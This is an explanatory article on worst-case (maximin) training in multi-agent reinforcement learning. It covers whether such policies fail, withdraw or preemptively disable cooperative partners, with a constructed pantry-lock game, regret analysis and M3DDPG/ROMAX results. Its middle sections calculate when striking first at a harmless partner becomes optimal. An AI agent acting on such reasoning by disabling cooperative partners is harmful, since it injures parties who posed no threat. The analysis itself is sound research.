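# How policies trained against worst-case partners behave with cooperative ones

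## Worst-case training and the question it raises about cooperative partners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each changing its behaviour to collect more reward. An agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, and they may behave differently after training. One response is to train an agent against the most damaging behaviour the others could show. Researchers use such methods to produce agents that still function when a teammate breaks down, makes mistakes or comes under an attacker's control.

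A robot cook might be trained in a kitchen with a saboteur that blocks the door, takes plates off the counter and throws away half-cooked soup. It learns to make some soup anyway. Its developers then pair it with a helpful robot that passes it tomatoes and keeps the door clear. The first robot may work with the helper as well as any other robot would. It may fumble because no partner has ever passed it a tomato. It may cook alone. If the pantry door has a lock, it may lock the helper inside before the helper has done anything.

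### Policies, returns and partners

The usual mathematical model of such a situation is the Markov game. As Littman defines it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), a Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. In the kitchen, a state records where the cooks, tomatoes and pots are. The game is fully cooperative if the reward functions are identical and zero-sum if they are exact opposites, but the functions may also overlap in part.

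A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In current work it is usually a neural network that outputs action probabilities or control values (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018, *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

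A "partner" here is any other agent whose actions affect the agent's return, whatever its intentions, including the saboteur. A cooperative partner pursues the joint task and does not try to lower the agent's return, though it may be slow or clumsy. Self-play means training or testing a policy with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play means testing it with partners it did not train with. Clean performance is the return a team earns when none of its agents is perturbed, faulty or hostile.

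### Two objectives

Write $U(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when its partner follows policy $\sigma$. Ordinary training maximises the average of this quantity over the partners that the agent meets, which come from some distribution $D$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\,[\,U(\pi,\sigma)\,]$$

Worst-case training replaces the average with a minimum over a set $B$ of allowed partner behaviours:

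$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\sigma\in B}\; U(\pi,\sigma)$$

Suppose a sharing cook scores 10 with the helper and 0 with the saboteur, while a guarding cook scores 4 with the helper and 3 with the saboteur. If the helper appears in nine of every ten training episodes and the saboteur in the other, sharing averages 9 and guarding averages 3.9, so ordinary training favours sharing. Worst-case training compares only the lowest scores, 0 for sharing and 3 for guarding, so it favours guarding. It would do so even if the saboteur appeared in only one episode in a million, because the lowest score does not depend on how often each partner appears.

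The objective here is to maximise the smallest return, so the correct term is "maximin". Most of the literature calls it "minimax", which means minimising the largest loss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, acknowledge the mismatch in a footnote but keep "minimax" for consistency with earlier work.

Littman's minimax-Q algorithm brought the idea into reinforcement learning. It modifies standard Q-learning so that the agent values each state by the best return it can secure there against the opponent's most damaging action. Littman applied it only to two-player zero-sum games and noted that this restriction leaves out cooperation. The pessimistic assumption is correct in zero-sum games, because the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. It is not obvious how a policy built on that assumption will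 behave with a cooperative partner, for whom it is false.

A policy that solves the maximin problem earns at least its worst-case value with every partner in $B$, including any cooperative ones. This guarantee does not determine how much more the agent earns, or the partner's return, which does not appear in the objective.

### How bad the worst case is allowed to be

If $B$ contains every conceivable behaviour, the cook has to prepare for a partner that only wrecks the kitchen, and there may be no useful way to do that. Most methods therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the imagined partner may depart from its normal behaviour. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) test trained teams by making a perturbed agent follow the mixture $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, where $\pi$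 is its normal policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is a random or hostile one. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 when they perturb every agent and to 0.2 when they perturb a single one. If $\epsilon$ is read as a probability, 0.2 means that one action in five, on average, comes from $\hat{\pi}$.

A budget can also take the form of a penalty. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets an imaginary adversary choose any partner behaviour $p$, but adds $\frac{1}{\tau}\mathrm{KL}(p,\sigma)$ to the agent's score, where the KL divergence measures how far $p$ lies from the partner's real behaviour $\sigma$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the adversary keeps to $\sigma$, and the agent is back to ordinary expected return. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the penalty vanishes and the agent faces the full worst case. Much of the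 disagreement in later results is due to where each method sits on this scale.

Methods also differ in what they let the adversary control. In this literature, an adversary is any policy or computed perturbation that lowers the learning agent's return during training. It may control single actions, as in M3DDPG (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019). At each update, M3DDPG moves the other agents' actions a small step in the direction that most reduces the learner's estimated return.

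The adversary may also be a whole policy. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which one network learns to minimise the victim's return while the victim learns to maximise it. Such an adversary can plan across an episode. For example, it could help by carrying tomatoes for five minutes and then empty the pot. In a cooperative game it can also engage in self-sabotage, ruining its own reward to ruin its partner's.

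The third possibility leaves each partner's behaviour alone and varies only how often the agent meets it. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) starts from a fixed population of partners and, during training, raises the probability of meeting those with which the policy currently does worst. These partners need not be hostile. The ten trained for a cooking game differed in how much weight they put on their own reward against the group's and in how strongly they avoided risk.

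Villin and colleagues' results show why it is risky to predict a policy's behavior from its objective alone. In one experiment the agent played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The training population held nine simple partners, including a pure cooperator, a pure defector and tit-for-tat. The maximin policy had the best guaranteed score, 3.00, against 2.00 for a policy trained on a uniform mix of the same partners, and it achieved this mostly by defecting. Its training had concentrated on the pure defector and cut off nearly all experience of cooperators, and Villin and colleagues observe that it had not learned how to respond when the other player cooperates. Its worst regret, the largest gap between what it scored in a pairing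 and what the best policy could have scored there, was 9.00, against 4.97 for the policy trained on the uniform mix. The 9.00 probably comes from pairing the policy with a copy of itself, since two copies that defect throughout get 3 points each, 9 fewer than the 12 they would each get by cooperating throughout.

In the cooking game, the same objective did better on nearly every measure. With partners that no method had trained on, the maximin policy averaged 195.7, compared with 151.4 for the policy trained on the uniform mix. With the worst of those partners, the scores were 66.0 and 33.6. Villin and colleagues suspect that the shifting mix of partners acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. Another reason may be that even the worst partner in the cooking population still cooked, whereas the worst partner in the prisoner's dilemma always defected.

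### Incompetence, withdrawal and preemptive hostility

When a policy does badly beside a cooperative partner, at least three different things may have happened.

The agent may be incompetent with a cooperative partner. It attempts the joint task but fails because its habits don't match the partner's. For example, it leaves plates on the left-hand counter, and the partner looks for them on the right. Ordinary self-play often produces this kind of failure without worst-case training.

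Withdrawal means guarding, keeping away or working alone instead of relying on a partner, without harming it. The Stag Hunt is a simple example. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. By the formula in Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), *The Price of Paranoia*, an agent that maximises expected return hunts stag once it puts the chance of its partner doing the same at (3 − 0)/(4 − 0), or 75%. The maximin agent hunts hare however confident it is in its partner. Two maximin agents get a total of 6, compared with 8 for two agents that trust each other.

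Preemptive hostility means harming or disabling a partner that has not been hostile, when the only benefit to the agent is protection against a possible attack. The definition excludes retaliation, because the partner has done nothing hostile, and greed, because the harm brings no other benefit. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor test for preemptive hostility. Defecting on a cooperator protects the agent against defection, but it also raises the agent's payoff from 4 to 5, so nobody can tell from the move alone whether the agent acted out of fear or for profit.

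(Free-riding, in which an agent leaves the costly part of a joint task to its partner, is a different failure again, and close to the opposite of withdrawal: the agent leans on the partner too much.)

The cross-play score, the measure researchers use first, does not distinguish these cases. Suppose each cook in the kitchen is rewarded for its own dishes, and the helper delivers 4 when the other cook stands idle. In a test, the agent delivers 4 dishes, well short of the 7 it delivers with familiar partners. It could get that same score in three ways. It may have misjudged the helper's habits and collided with it, so the helper delivered only 3. It may have kept to its own corner, so the helper delivered its usual 4. Or it may have locked the helper in the pantry, so the helper delivered none.

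Low scores caused by deliberate sabotage have already misled researchers in a related line of work, which trains sets of agents to have different conventions by rewarding them for scoring badly when paired with one another (cross-play). *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that learned "handshakes", opening moves that reveal whether the partner is a familiar one, and sabotaged the game if the handshake failed. Their cross-play scores were low, as intended, yet their conventions could be practically the same. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) deals with an environment where an agent could spoil an episode by walking out of bounds, and the researchers had to count early terminations separately from the scores to find out how often that happened. These agents had an explicit incentive to do badly in cross-play, so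 they are not evidence about what worst-case training does, but they show that a second measurement is needed alongside the score to detect sabotage.

The second measurement is the partner's own return, compared with what the partner earns when the agent does nothing. A stag hunter whose companion goes after hare earns 0 instead of 4, but it would also earn 0 if the companion stayed at home, so the lower return doesn't show that the companion did damage. A return near the baseline suggests that the agent withdrew, while a return well below it means that the agent did damage. Identifying the kind of damage requires looking at the agent's actions, since colliding in a doorway and locking a pantry can reduce the partner's return equally. Comparing the two agents' returns with each other is less informative. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*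 (2026) reports that its risk-averse agents earned as much as their partners or more in every pairing in Overcooked, a cooking game, but such a gap can arise because one cook does well or because the other does badly.

Studies seldom report the partner's return against such a baseline, and in many environments they could not. Li, Mao and colleagues test robustness in four environments, ranging from robot hands to traffic control, that give all agents a single shared reward, so the partner has no separate return to measure. Villin and colleagues score only the agents that run the policy under test. In their cooking game, every delivered soup gives both players 20 points, so an agent that disabled its partner would usually lower its own score.

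Whether worst-case training makes an agent more likely to attack a harmless partner is therefore largely untested. Many standard cooperative benchmarks cannot test this because they give agents no action that disables a partner. In the cooking game, a player can walk, pick things up, put them down and stand in the way, so the most hostile thing it can do is obstruct its partner. The absence of attacks in that game is therefore not evidence in either direction.

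## A small game in which worst-case play sometimes strikes first

Suppose the kitchen pantry has a lock, so that one cook can disable the other by locking them in. The agent chooses once among three actions, before its partner has done anything. It can work openly, sharing the counter and the ingredients. It can withdraw by guarding, which means keeping its own stock within reach and cooking more slowly. Or it can strike, locking the partner in the pantry and cooking alone. The partner either cooperates or attacks. This game is a constructed example, and its payoffs are not taken from any study.

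| Agent's action | Agent's return if the partner cooperates | Agent's return if the partner attacks | Cooperating partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Guard | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Strike | 3 | 3 | −10 |

Striking yields 3 in both cases because a partner behind a locked door can neither help nor harm the agent. Greed could explain defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot explain striking here, because striking is the agent's worst choice with a cooperative partner. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) separates two motives for attacking in a model of war between armed groups. A group's predatory incentive is what it gains by attacking a peaceful opponent instead of keeping the peace. Its preemptive incentive is what it gains by attacking an aggressive opponent instead of waiting to be attacked. Measured against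 open work, the agent's predatory incentive is 3 − 10 = −7 and its preemptive incentive is 3 − (−10) = 13.

### Thresholds for guarding and striking

Let the adversary make the partner attack with probability up to *e*, the perturbation budget. An attack never raises the agent's return, so the adversary always spends the whole budget, and the worst-case values are:

- work openly: 10(1 − *e*) − 10*e* = 10 − 20*e*
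- guard: 6(1 − *e*) + 2*e* = 6 − 4*e*
- strike: 3

The agent works openly while *e* is below 0.25, guards from 0.25 to 0.75, and strikes above 0.75. Choosing at random among the actions cannot improve on this, because the value of a mixture is the average of its actions' values.

Single-agent robust reinforcement learning uses similar budgets. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), an adversary takes control with a fixed probability and performs the worst possible action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) makes that probability an upper limit, as here. In both papers the adversary overrides the agent's own actions, whereas in the kitchen it overrides the partner's.

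In this game, a worst-case agent with a budget of 0.8 acts exactly like an ordinary agent whose partners attack four times in five. Training with more peaceful partners would change the ordinary agent's policy, but the worst-case agent would still lock the helper in the pantry, even if no partner had ever attacked. With the budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 that Li, Mao and colleagues used in their robustness tests, the worst-case agent would work openly, so a tight bound on the adversary can stop the agent from striking first.

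Taking away the option to guard lowers the threshold for striking from 0.75 to 0.35, the point where 10 − 20*e* falls to 3. Nuclear strategists worked out this calculation long ago. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considered a government that can either wait or launch an all-out attack, and he defined its "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy strike at which the two options are equally good:

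$$\text{critical risk}=\frac{\text{peace}-\text{strike first}}{\text{peace}-\text{struck first}}$$

The critical risk is (10 − 3)/(10 + 10) = 0.35 for open work and (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 0.75 for guarding. Ellsberg wanted the Soviet Union's critical risk to be high, so that an ambiguous radar warning would not make an attack look sensible. He mainly recommended making American retaliatory forces harder to destroy, for instance by using submarines and mobile missiles, to reduce what the Soviet Union could gain by striking first. The equivalent in the kitchen is a partner that is hard to lock in. If the payoff for striking were 2 instead of 3, the critical risk for a guarding agent would be (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1, and the agent would have no reason to strike even if its partner were certain to attack.

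With a fully cooperative partner, the agent gets a return of 10 by working openly, 6 by guarding and 3 by striking. Compared with working openly, guarding lowers the partner's return by 4 and striking lowers it by 20, so the partner's return distinguishes striking from guarding much more clearly than the agent's does.

### Regret as the worst-case measure

Ranking actions by their lowest return is one of several ways to choose without trusting any probabilities. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had already made an axiomatic study of such criteria. The one that matters most here is minimax regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ with a partner $\sigma$ is the gap between the best return any policy could get with that partner and the return that $\pi$ gets:

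$$R(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)$$

A minimax-regret agent makes its largest regret as small as possible. When the adversary has its full budget, *e* = 1, the agent that maximises its lowest return strikes. The best available return is then 10 with a cooperator and 3 with an attacker, so the regrets are 0 and 13 for open work, 4 and 1 for guarding, and 7 and 0 for striking. If the minimax-regret agent has to pick a single action, it guards, because guarding has the smallest maximum regret, 4.

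It does slightly better by mixing. If it works openly with probability *p* and guards otherwise, its regret is 4(1 − *p*) with a cooperator and 13*p* + (1 − *p*) with an attacker. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at *p* = 3/16, so it guards with probability 13/16 and has a maximum regret of 3.25. Adding any probability of striking would raise that maximum, because against a partner that attacks one time in four, the expected regret is 3.25 for open work and for guarding but 5.25 for striking. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) notes that randomised answers are common with this criterion, although it considers only deterministic policies.

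The two criteria disagree because the agent does badly against an attacker whatever it chooses. Maximin counts the whole loss, while regret counts only the part that a better choice would have avoided. Villin and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer regret in training. If some partner reduces every policy to the same low score, an adversary that minimises return can keep presenting that partner, and the learner learns nothing. An adversary that maximises regret would not choose that partner, because every policy has zero regret with it.

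In exchange, the agent accepts a weaker guarantee. Against an attacker, the 13/16 mixture returns −0.25 on average, whereas striking would have secured 3. Villin and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their three-round prisoner's dilemma. On the training partners, the minimax-regret policy had a worst regret of 3.79, compared with 9.00 for the maximin policy, but its guaranteed score was 2.26 instead of 3.00. The minimax-regret policy did less well in the cooking game. With unfamiliar partners, it averaged 172.2 and the maximin policy averaged 195.7. Their worst regrets, 248.2 and 266.4 respectively, were too close to separate given the spread between training runs. Computing regret requires knowing the best possible return with every partner. Villin and colleagues had to estimate these returns by further training, and errors in the estimates may partly explain the policy's weaker results.

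*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also describes minimax regret as less conservative than optimising the worst-case expected value. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the payoffs for success and failure are far enough apart. Under the same conditions, maximin may not select such a policy.

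Minimising regret does not always prevent a first strike. Without the option to guard, the minimax-regret agent works openly with probability 7/20 and strikes with probability 13/20, for a maximum regret of 4.55. The helper stays out of the pantry only when the agent minimises regret and also has a decent defence. A designer could also narrow the set of partners. *ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent to minimise its worst regret over partners that are competent at the task, and argues that the agent will cooperate well with competent strangers. If a similar rule excluded the attacker, only the helper would remain and the agent would work openly.

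### Adding time

A disabled partner stays disabled, which is an advantage of striking that doesn't show up in a single round. Suppose the game lasts several rounds and the adversary always attacks. Guarding yields 2 a round. In this version, striking yields −5 in the first round, because of the struggle at the pantry door, and 4 a round afterwards, when the agent has the kitchen to itself. After *n* rounds the guarding agent has 2*n* and the striking agent has 4*n* − 9. Guarding leads by 8 to 7 after four rounds, but striking leads by 11 to 10 after five, and its lead grows by 2 every round.

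Discounting shortens the effective horizon. In an endless game with discount factor γ, an agent facing this adversary does better by striking than by guarding when γ is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Reinforcement learning researchers often use values such as 0.99, so striking would be the better choice for an agent trained in the usual way.

In a longer game, striking also becomes the better choice at smaller budgets. If the partner attacks in each round with probability *e*, guarding earns 6 − 4*e* a round, and striking earns more once *e* exceeds 1/2 + 9/(4*n*). This threshold is 0.95 for five rounds and about 0.61 for twenty. It never falls below one half, however long the game, because below that rate guarding earns more than the 4 a round the agent makes alone.

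Repetition gives the agent a further option, which is to wait and see. Over twenty rounds, three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Partner always attacks | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 71 | 71 |
| Guard, and strike after the first attack | 69 | 120 |
| Work openly, and strike after the first attack | 57 | 200 |

Only the first plan is preemptive, since the other two harm the partner only in retaliation. An agent that maximises its lowest return over these two partners picks the first plan, giving up 49 points with a cooperator to gain 2 with an attacker. Its regret with the cooperator is 129, because it could have earned 200. Working openly until attacked has a maximum regret of 14. Telling partners apart can therefore improve the agent's return a great deal in this game, but under maximin that improvement counts only where it raises the lowest return.

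### Conditions for a first strike

An agent has reason to strike first only if striking removes the threat. If the lock were so flimsy that an attacker broke out, an agent that struck would get 3 with a cooperator and −2 with an attacker. Guarding would be better in both cases, so the agent would have no reason to strike at any budget. Blocking a doorway in the standard cooking game is closer to the flimsy lock than to the sound one.

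For the agent to strike first, guarding must also either lower the payoff with a cooperator too much or protect too little against an attacker. Suppose guarding yields 4 with a cooperator and 0 with an attacker, instead of 6 and 2. It is then never the best choice in the one-round game. Open work is better up to a budget of 0.35 and striking is better beyond that, so the agent switches directly from full cooperation to striking. If guarding yielded 3 or more against an attacker, the agent would never need to strike in the one-round game.

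The other two conditions, a large budget and a long horizon, can partly substitute for each other, as the repeated game shows. The case for a long horizon is weaker when the agent and its partner are not alone. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. The agent's objective in the paper is to survive for as many steps as possible, and it can never be sure that it has detected everyone nearby.

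In one example, the agent's neighbour is certain to attack in every step after the first. The agent survives a step without an attack with probability 0.9, an attack kills it with probability 0.99, and its own strike succeeds with probability 0.9. If nobody else is around, then over the first step and two later ones the agent is alive at the start of an average of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor collaborates. Dam then allows for agents it has not noticed, who may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour themselves. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if it thinks the probability of any such intervention is at most 0.445. This limit falls to 0.398 with six later steps and 0.039 with two hundred.

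Above those limits, whether striking is better depends on the agent's beliefs, so the limits show when facts about the neighbour alone are enough to justify it. The sharp decline also depends on the possibility of help. An agent that strikes still has a one-in-ten chance of dying in every quiet step, which caps what it can gain from a longer game. If it holds back, an unseen helper could keep it alive through nearly all of the remaining steps. When Dam rules out help, the three limits become 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474, and the horizon makes almost no difference.

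Bystanders can also give the agent a reason to strike. In another of Dam's examples, the neighbour never attacks, yet striking it raises the agent's expected presence from 1.97 to 4.87 steps out of seven. The strike exposes the agent to a weak attacker, which goes first and usually fails. A much stronger attacker, now less sure of finding the agent still there, uses its one attack elsewhere. The effect depends on a fairly delicate arrangement of unseen enemies, so there is no reason to expect it in a two-player kitchen.

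### What the game leaves out

The most serious omission is that the partner does not react to what the agent does. It is equally likely to attack whether the agent shares its tomatoes, hoards them or stands by the pantry with a key. Real partners and partners that learn do react. If the partner could retaliate, the agent would have less reason to strike. The agent would also have more reason to work openly if the partner became more helpful as trust grew.

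Each side's reactions to the other can also raise the risk of a first strike. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side responds to the other's fear, and to the other's worry about its own fear. Ellsberg illustrated the problem with a proposal to place vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would probably not survive a Soviet attack, but they would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would then have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an American strike. A lock on the pantry door could have the same effect on a cook who notices that only the other cook has the key.

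Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its two groups hold slightly different private beliefs about the value of peace, so neither is sure what the other will do. When the groups are evenly matched, peace survives a very small amount of this uncertainty only if the predatory and preemptive incentives add up to less than zero. Suppose both cooks have the agent's payoffs and can only work openly or strike. The sum is −7 + 13 = 6, and peace breaks down even though neither cook would gain by attacking a peaceful one. If they guard instead of working openly, the sum is −3 + 1 = −2 and peace holds. The model fits the kitchen only loosely, because it assumes that surprising a peaceful opponent has a higher payoff than attacking at the same moment, and in the kitchen both have a payoff of 3. Still, it suggests that a good defence, besides protecting the agent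 that has it, gives the other side less reason to expect a first strike.

The game also assumes that the agent knows every payoff and solves the problem exactly. A neural network has to learn by trial and error that the pantry locks and that an empty kitchen is worth 4 a round. It may never learn to strike, even when striking is optimal. It may also fail to learn to cooperate at a low budget, when cooperating is optimal, just as the maximin policy of Villin and colleagues failed to learn how to act with a cooperator it had rarely encountered.

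## M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all others were hostile

Li and colleagues published M3DDPG (minimax multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) in 2019. It was an early way for a neural network to learn how much its partner's worst behaviour would reduce its return when actions are continuous, such as steering and pushing. Its stated objective assumes that all the other agents, including teammates, act to minimise the learner's return. The actual procedure is much milder, which limits what its results can show about cooperative partners.

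### A critic that takes in every agent's action

M3DDPG modifies the MADDPG algorithm from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). In both, each agent has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy, which chooses an action based on the agent's own observation alone. The critic uses the observations and actions of all the agents to estimate the return that its agent will collect from that point on. Agents use the critic only during training.

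A critic that received only its own agent's action would have trouble learning anything stable. Early in training, putting a pot on the stove might produce soup because the helper fills the pot. Later the helper's behavior changes, and the same action produces no soup. When the critic also receives the helper's action, it can learn that the outcome depends on that action.

During training, the agents play the game with some random noise added to their actions. The program stores every step and regularly draws a batch of stored steps to adjust the networks. In MADDPG, it moves agent *i*'s critic towards this target:

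$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward the agent received, $x'$ is what all the agents observed next, and $a_1', \dots, a_N'$ are the actions their policies would then choose. $Q_i'$ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady. The program then uses the critic to calculate how a small change in the agent's action would change its estimated return, and adjusts the actor to raise that estimate.

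M3DDPG puts a minimum over the other agents' actions into the target:

$$y = r_i + \gamma \min_{a_j',\; j\neq i} Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

The agent's own next action still comes from its policy, but the others' actions are now those that minimize its estimated return. Each target depends on a critic trained on targets with the same minimum, so the critic estimates the current reward plus the return the agent would get if the others took the most damaging actions at every later step. The actor's update makes the same substitution, improving the agent's action on the assumption that the others respond to it in the most damaging way.

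In M3DDPG, the imagined partners have an advantage because they choose their actions after the agent has committed to its own. Littman's minimax-Q lets the agent randomise, so an opponent cannot predict its move and exploit it. M3DDPG's policies are deterministic, so they lack this protection.

### One small step in place of the minimum

Minimax-Q could check an opponent's few possible moves one by one. With continuous actions there are infinitely many moves, and the critic is too irregular a function to minimise exactly. The program could search for the minimum by taking many small downhill steps, but it would have to do so at every update, which Li and colleagues considered too expensive. They take a single step instead:

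$$\hat{a}_j = a_j - \alpha\,\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_i$$

The gradient $g_j$ points toward the change in partner *j*'s action that would raise the agent's estimated return fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and α sets its length. The idea comes from adversarial training of classifiers, which shifts each input slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

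Suppose the helper is moving towards the counter with velocity (0.8, 0.6), the gradient is (3, 4), and α is 0.1:

$$(0.8,\,0.6) - 0.1\times\frac{(3,\,4)}{5} = (0.74,\,0.52)$$

The cook's estimated return falls by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The imagined helper still walks to the counter, but a little more slowly and about two degrees off course. If the same drop occurred at every step of a 25-step episode with a discount factor of 0.95, the total loss would be about 7.2.

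A step of fixed length can be too large when the partner is hardly moving. If the helper's velocity were (0.08, 0.06), the same step would change it to (0.02, −0.02), which points in a different direction. Li and colleagues saw unstable training in some harder environments and suspected this kind of problem, so they offer a variant that multiplies the step by the size of the partner's action. In this example, the variant would give (0.074, 0.052).

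α is M3DDPG's perturbation budget. At zero, the algorithm is simply MADDPG. A larger α should make the policy more robust, but the single step becomes a worse guide to the true minimum, and the agents may fail to learn at all. The budget also means something different from the one in the pantry game, where the partner launched a full attack with probability *e*. In M3DDPG the imagined partner always misbehaves, but only slightly. An α of 0.1 turns a helper into a worse helper, and nobody needs to lock up a worse helper.

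Sun, Kim and How (2021) object in *ROMAX* that a single gradient step finds only the worst behaviour near what the partner is already doing. For example, the cook's estimated return might be 10 when the helper behaves normally, 9.5 when it drifts off course, and −10 when it turns round and barricades the door. The gradient at the helper's normal behaviour leads to the drift and contains no information about the barricade, so M3DDPG trains the cook only for the drift. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

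The value after one step is an upper bound on the worst case, because it can never be lower than the true minimum over the allowed actions. Training can raise this bound without raising the worst case itself. In the example, the cook might learn to get 9.8 with a drifting helper while its return with a barricading one stays at −10 or gets worse.

ROMAX replaces the critic with a simpler function that never exceeds it over the allowed partner actions, and minimises that instead. The result is a guaranteed lower bound, but it can be far too low, especially early in training, so Sun and colleagues mix it with the ordinary estimate. They describe the result as an approximation to the *globally* worst situation, but the search covers only a small ball around the partners' actual actions, with a maximum radius of 0.1 in their settings, which would usually exclude a helper barricading the door.

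### The training partners are real and not hostile

M3DDPG uses the perturbed actions only to calculate updates. During play, each agent follows its own policy plus exploration noise, and the replay buffer stores the actions it takes. No agent earns a reward for hurting the learner unless the game itself provides one, as a competitive game does for opponents.

A cook trained with M3DDPG always trains with a partner that is trying to make soup, so it gets plenty of practice working with a cooperative partner. Villin and colleagues' maximin policy got almost no such practice in the prisoner's dilemma. There is therefore less reason to expect an M3DDPG agent to be incompetent with a cooperative partner, at least one like those it trained with.

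However, the agent never meets a teammate that has turned against it. The critic learns from stored steps in which the partner was mostly being useful, so its estimates are likely to be unreliable for very different behaviour. A policy can learn to lock up its partner preemptively only if unlocked partners do damage during training and locked ones do not. M3DDPG supplies small imagined deviations but no experience of an attack, so even in a game that allowed preemptive hostility, it would be a weak test of whether worst-case training leads to it.

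### Results against opponents

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games from the "particle world", a flat simulated space in which simple agents move around landmarks. All four mix cooperation with competition:

- **Covert communication:** Alice sends Bob a message, encoded with a key that only they know, while Eve tries to reconstruct it.
- **Keep-away:** two agents try to reach a landmark and push an opponent away from it, while the opponent tries to occupy it.
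- **Physical deception:** two agents know which of two landmarks is the target. Only one of them has to reach it, so they spread out over both landmarks to mislead an opponent that doesn't know.
- **Predator-prey:** three slow predators chase one faster prey around two large obstacles, and earn a reward each time they collide with it.

The researchers chose α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and evaluated every policy on the same 2,500 starting configurations. In the first test, they matched teams trained with M3DDPG against opponents trained with MADDPG, and the other way round. In all four games, the cooperating team scored highest when it was trained with M3DDPG and its opponents with MADDPG, and lowest when the methods were swapped.

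In the second test, Li and colleagues froze each trained team and trained a new opponent from scratch, with a reward equal to the negative of the team's. This test was harsher because the ordinary opponents in these games have goals of their own, which are not always the exact opposite of the team's. The M3DDPG teams again earned more in all four games. The damage an opponent could do varied by game. Eve has little chance without the key, while the opponent in physical deception may be able to infer the target from how the two agents start to move.

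Both tests changed the opponents but not the teammates. No agent was paired with a teammate trained by a different method, so the results do not show how M3DDPG agents behave with unfamiliar cooperative partners.

The paper addresses teammates most directly in a remark about how to set α. Li and colleagues write that in a mixed game, perturbing only the competitors should ideally be enough, but they found that smaller perturbations to collaborators also helped. They give no figures for this. If the finding is right, mild pessimism about a teammate can improve a policy, perhaps because it stops the agent from relying on the teammate being in exactly the right place. Using smaller perturbations for teammates also means that M3DDPG can in practice treat them as less hostile than opponents, although the stated objective makes no such distinction.

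Sun and colleagues later ran two of the same games with five training runs per method. Their results agree with the original ones in predator-prey but not in physical deception. Against MADDPG prey, predators trained with M3DDPG earned 0.307 per step, while predators trained with MADDPG earned −0.017. In physical deception, the M3DDPG team earned 0.248 per step against an opponent trained with MADDPG, while the MADDPG team earned 0.482.

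The results of the second comparison probably reflect familiarity with the opponent more than pessimism. When each team faced an opponent trained with its own method, M3DDPG scored 0.467, almost the same as MADDPG's 0.482. Both methods lost about half their reward against the other's opponent. Worst-case training is supposed to reduce this dependence on familiar opponents, but it does not seem to have done so in this game.

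Adding up the scores for both sides of the game against all the methods tested gives the following totals:

| Game | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | −2.187 | −1.533 | −0.053 |
| Physical deception | −1.463 | −1.552 | −0.805 |

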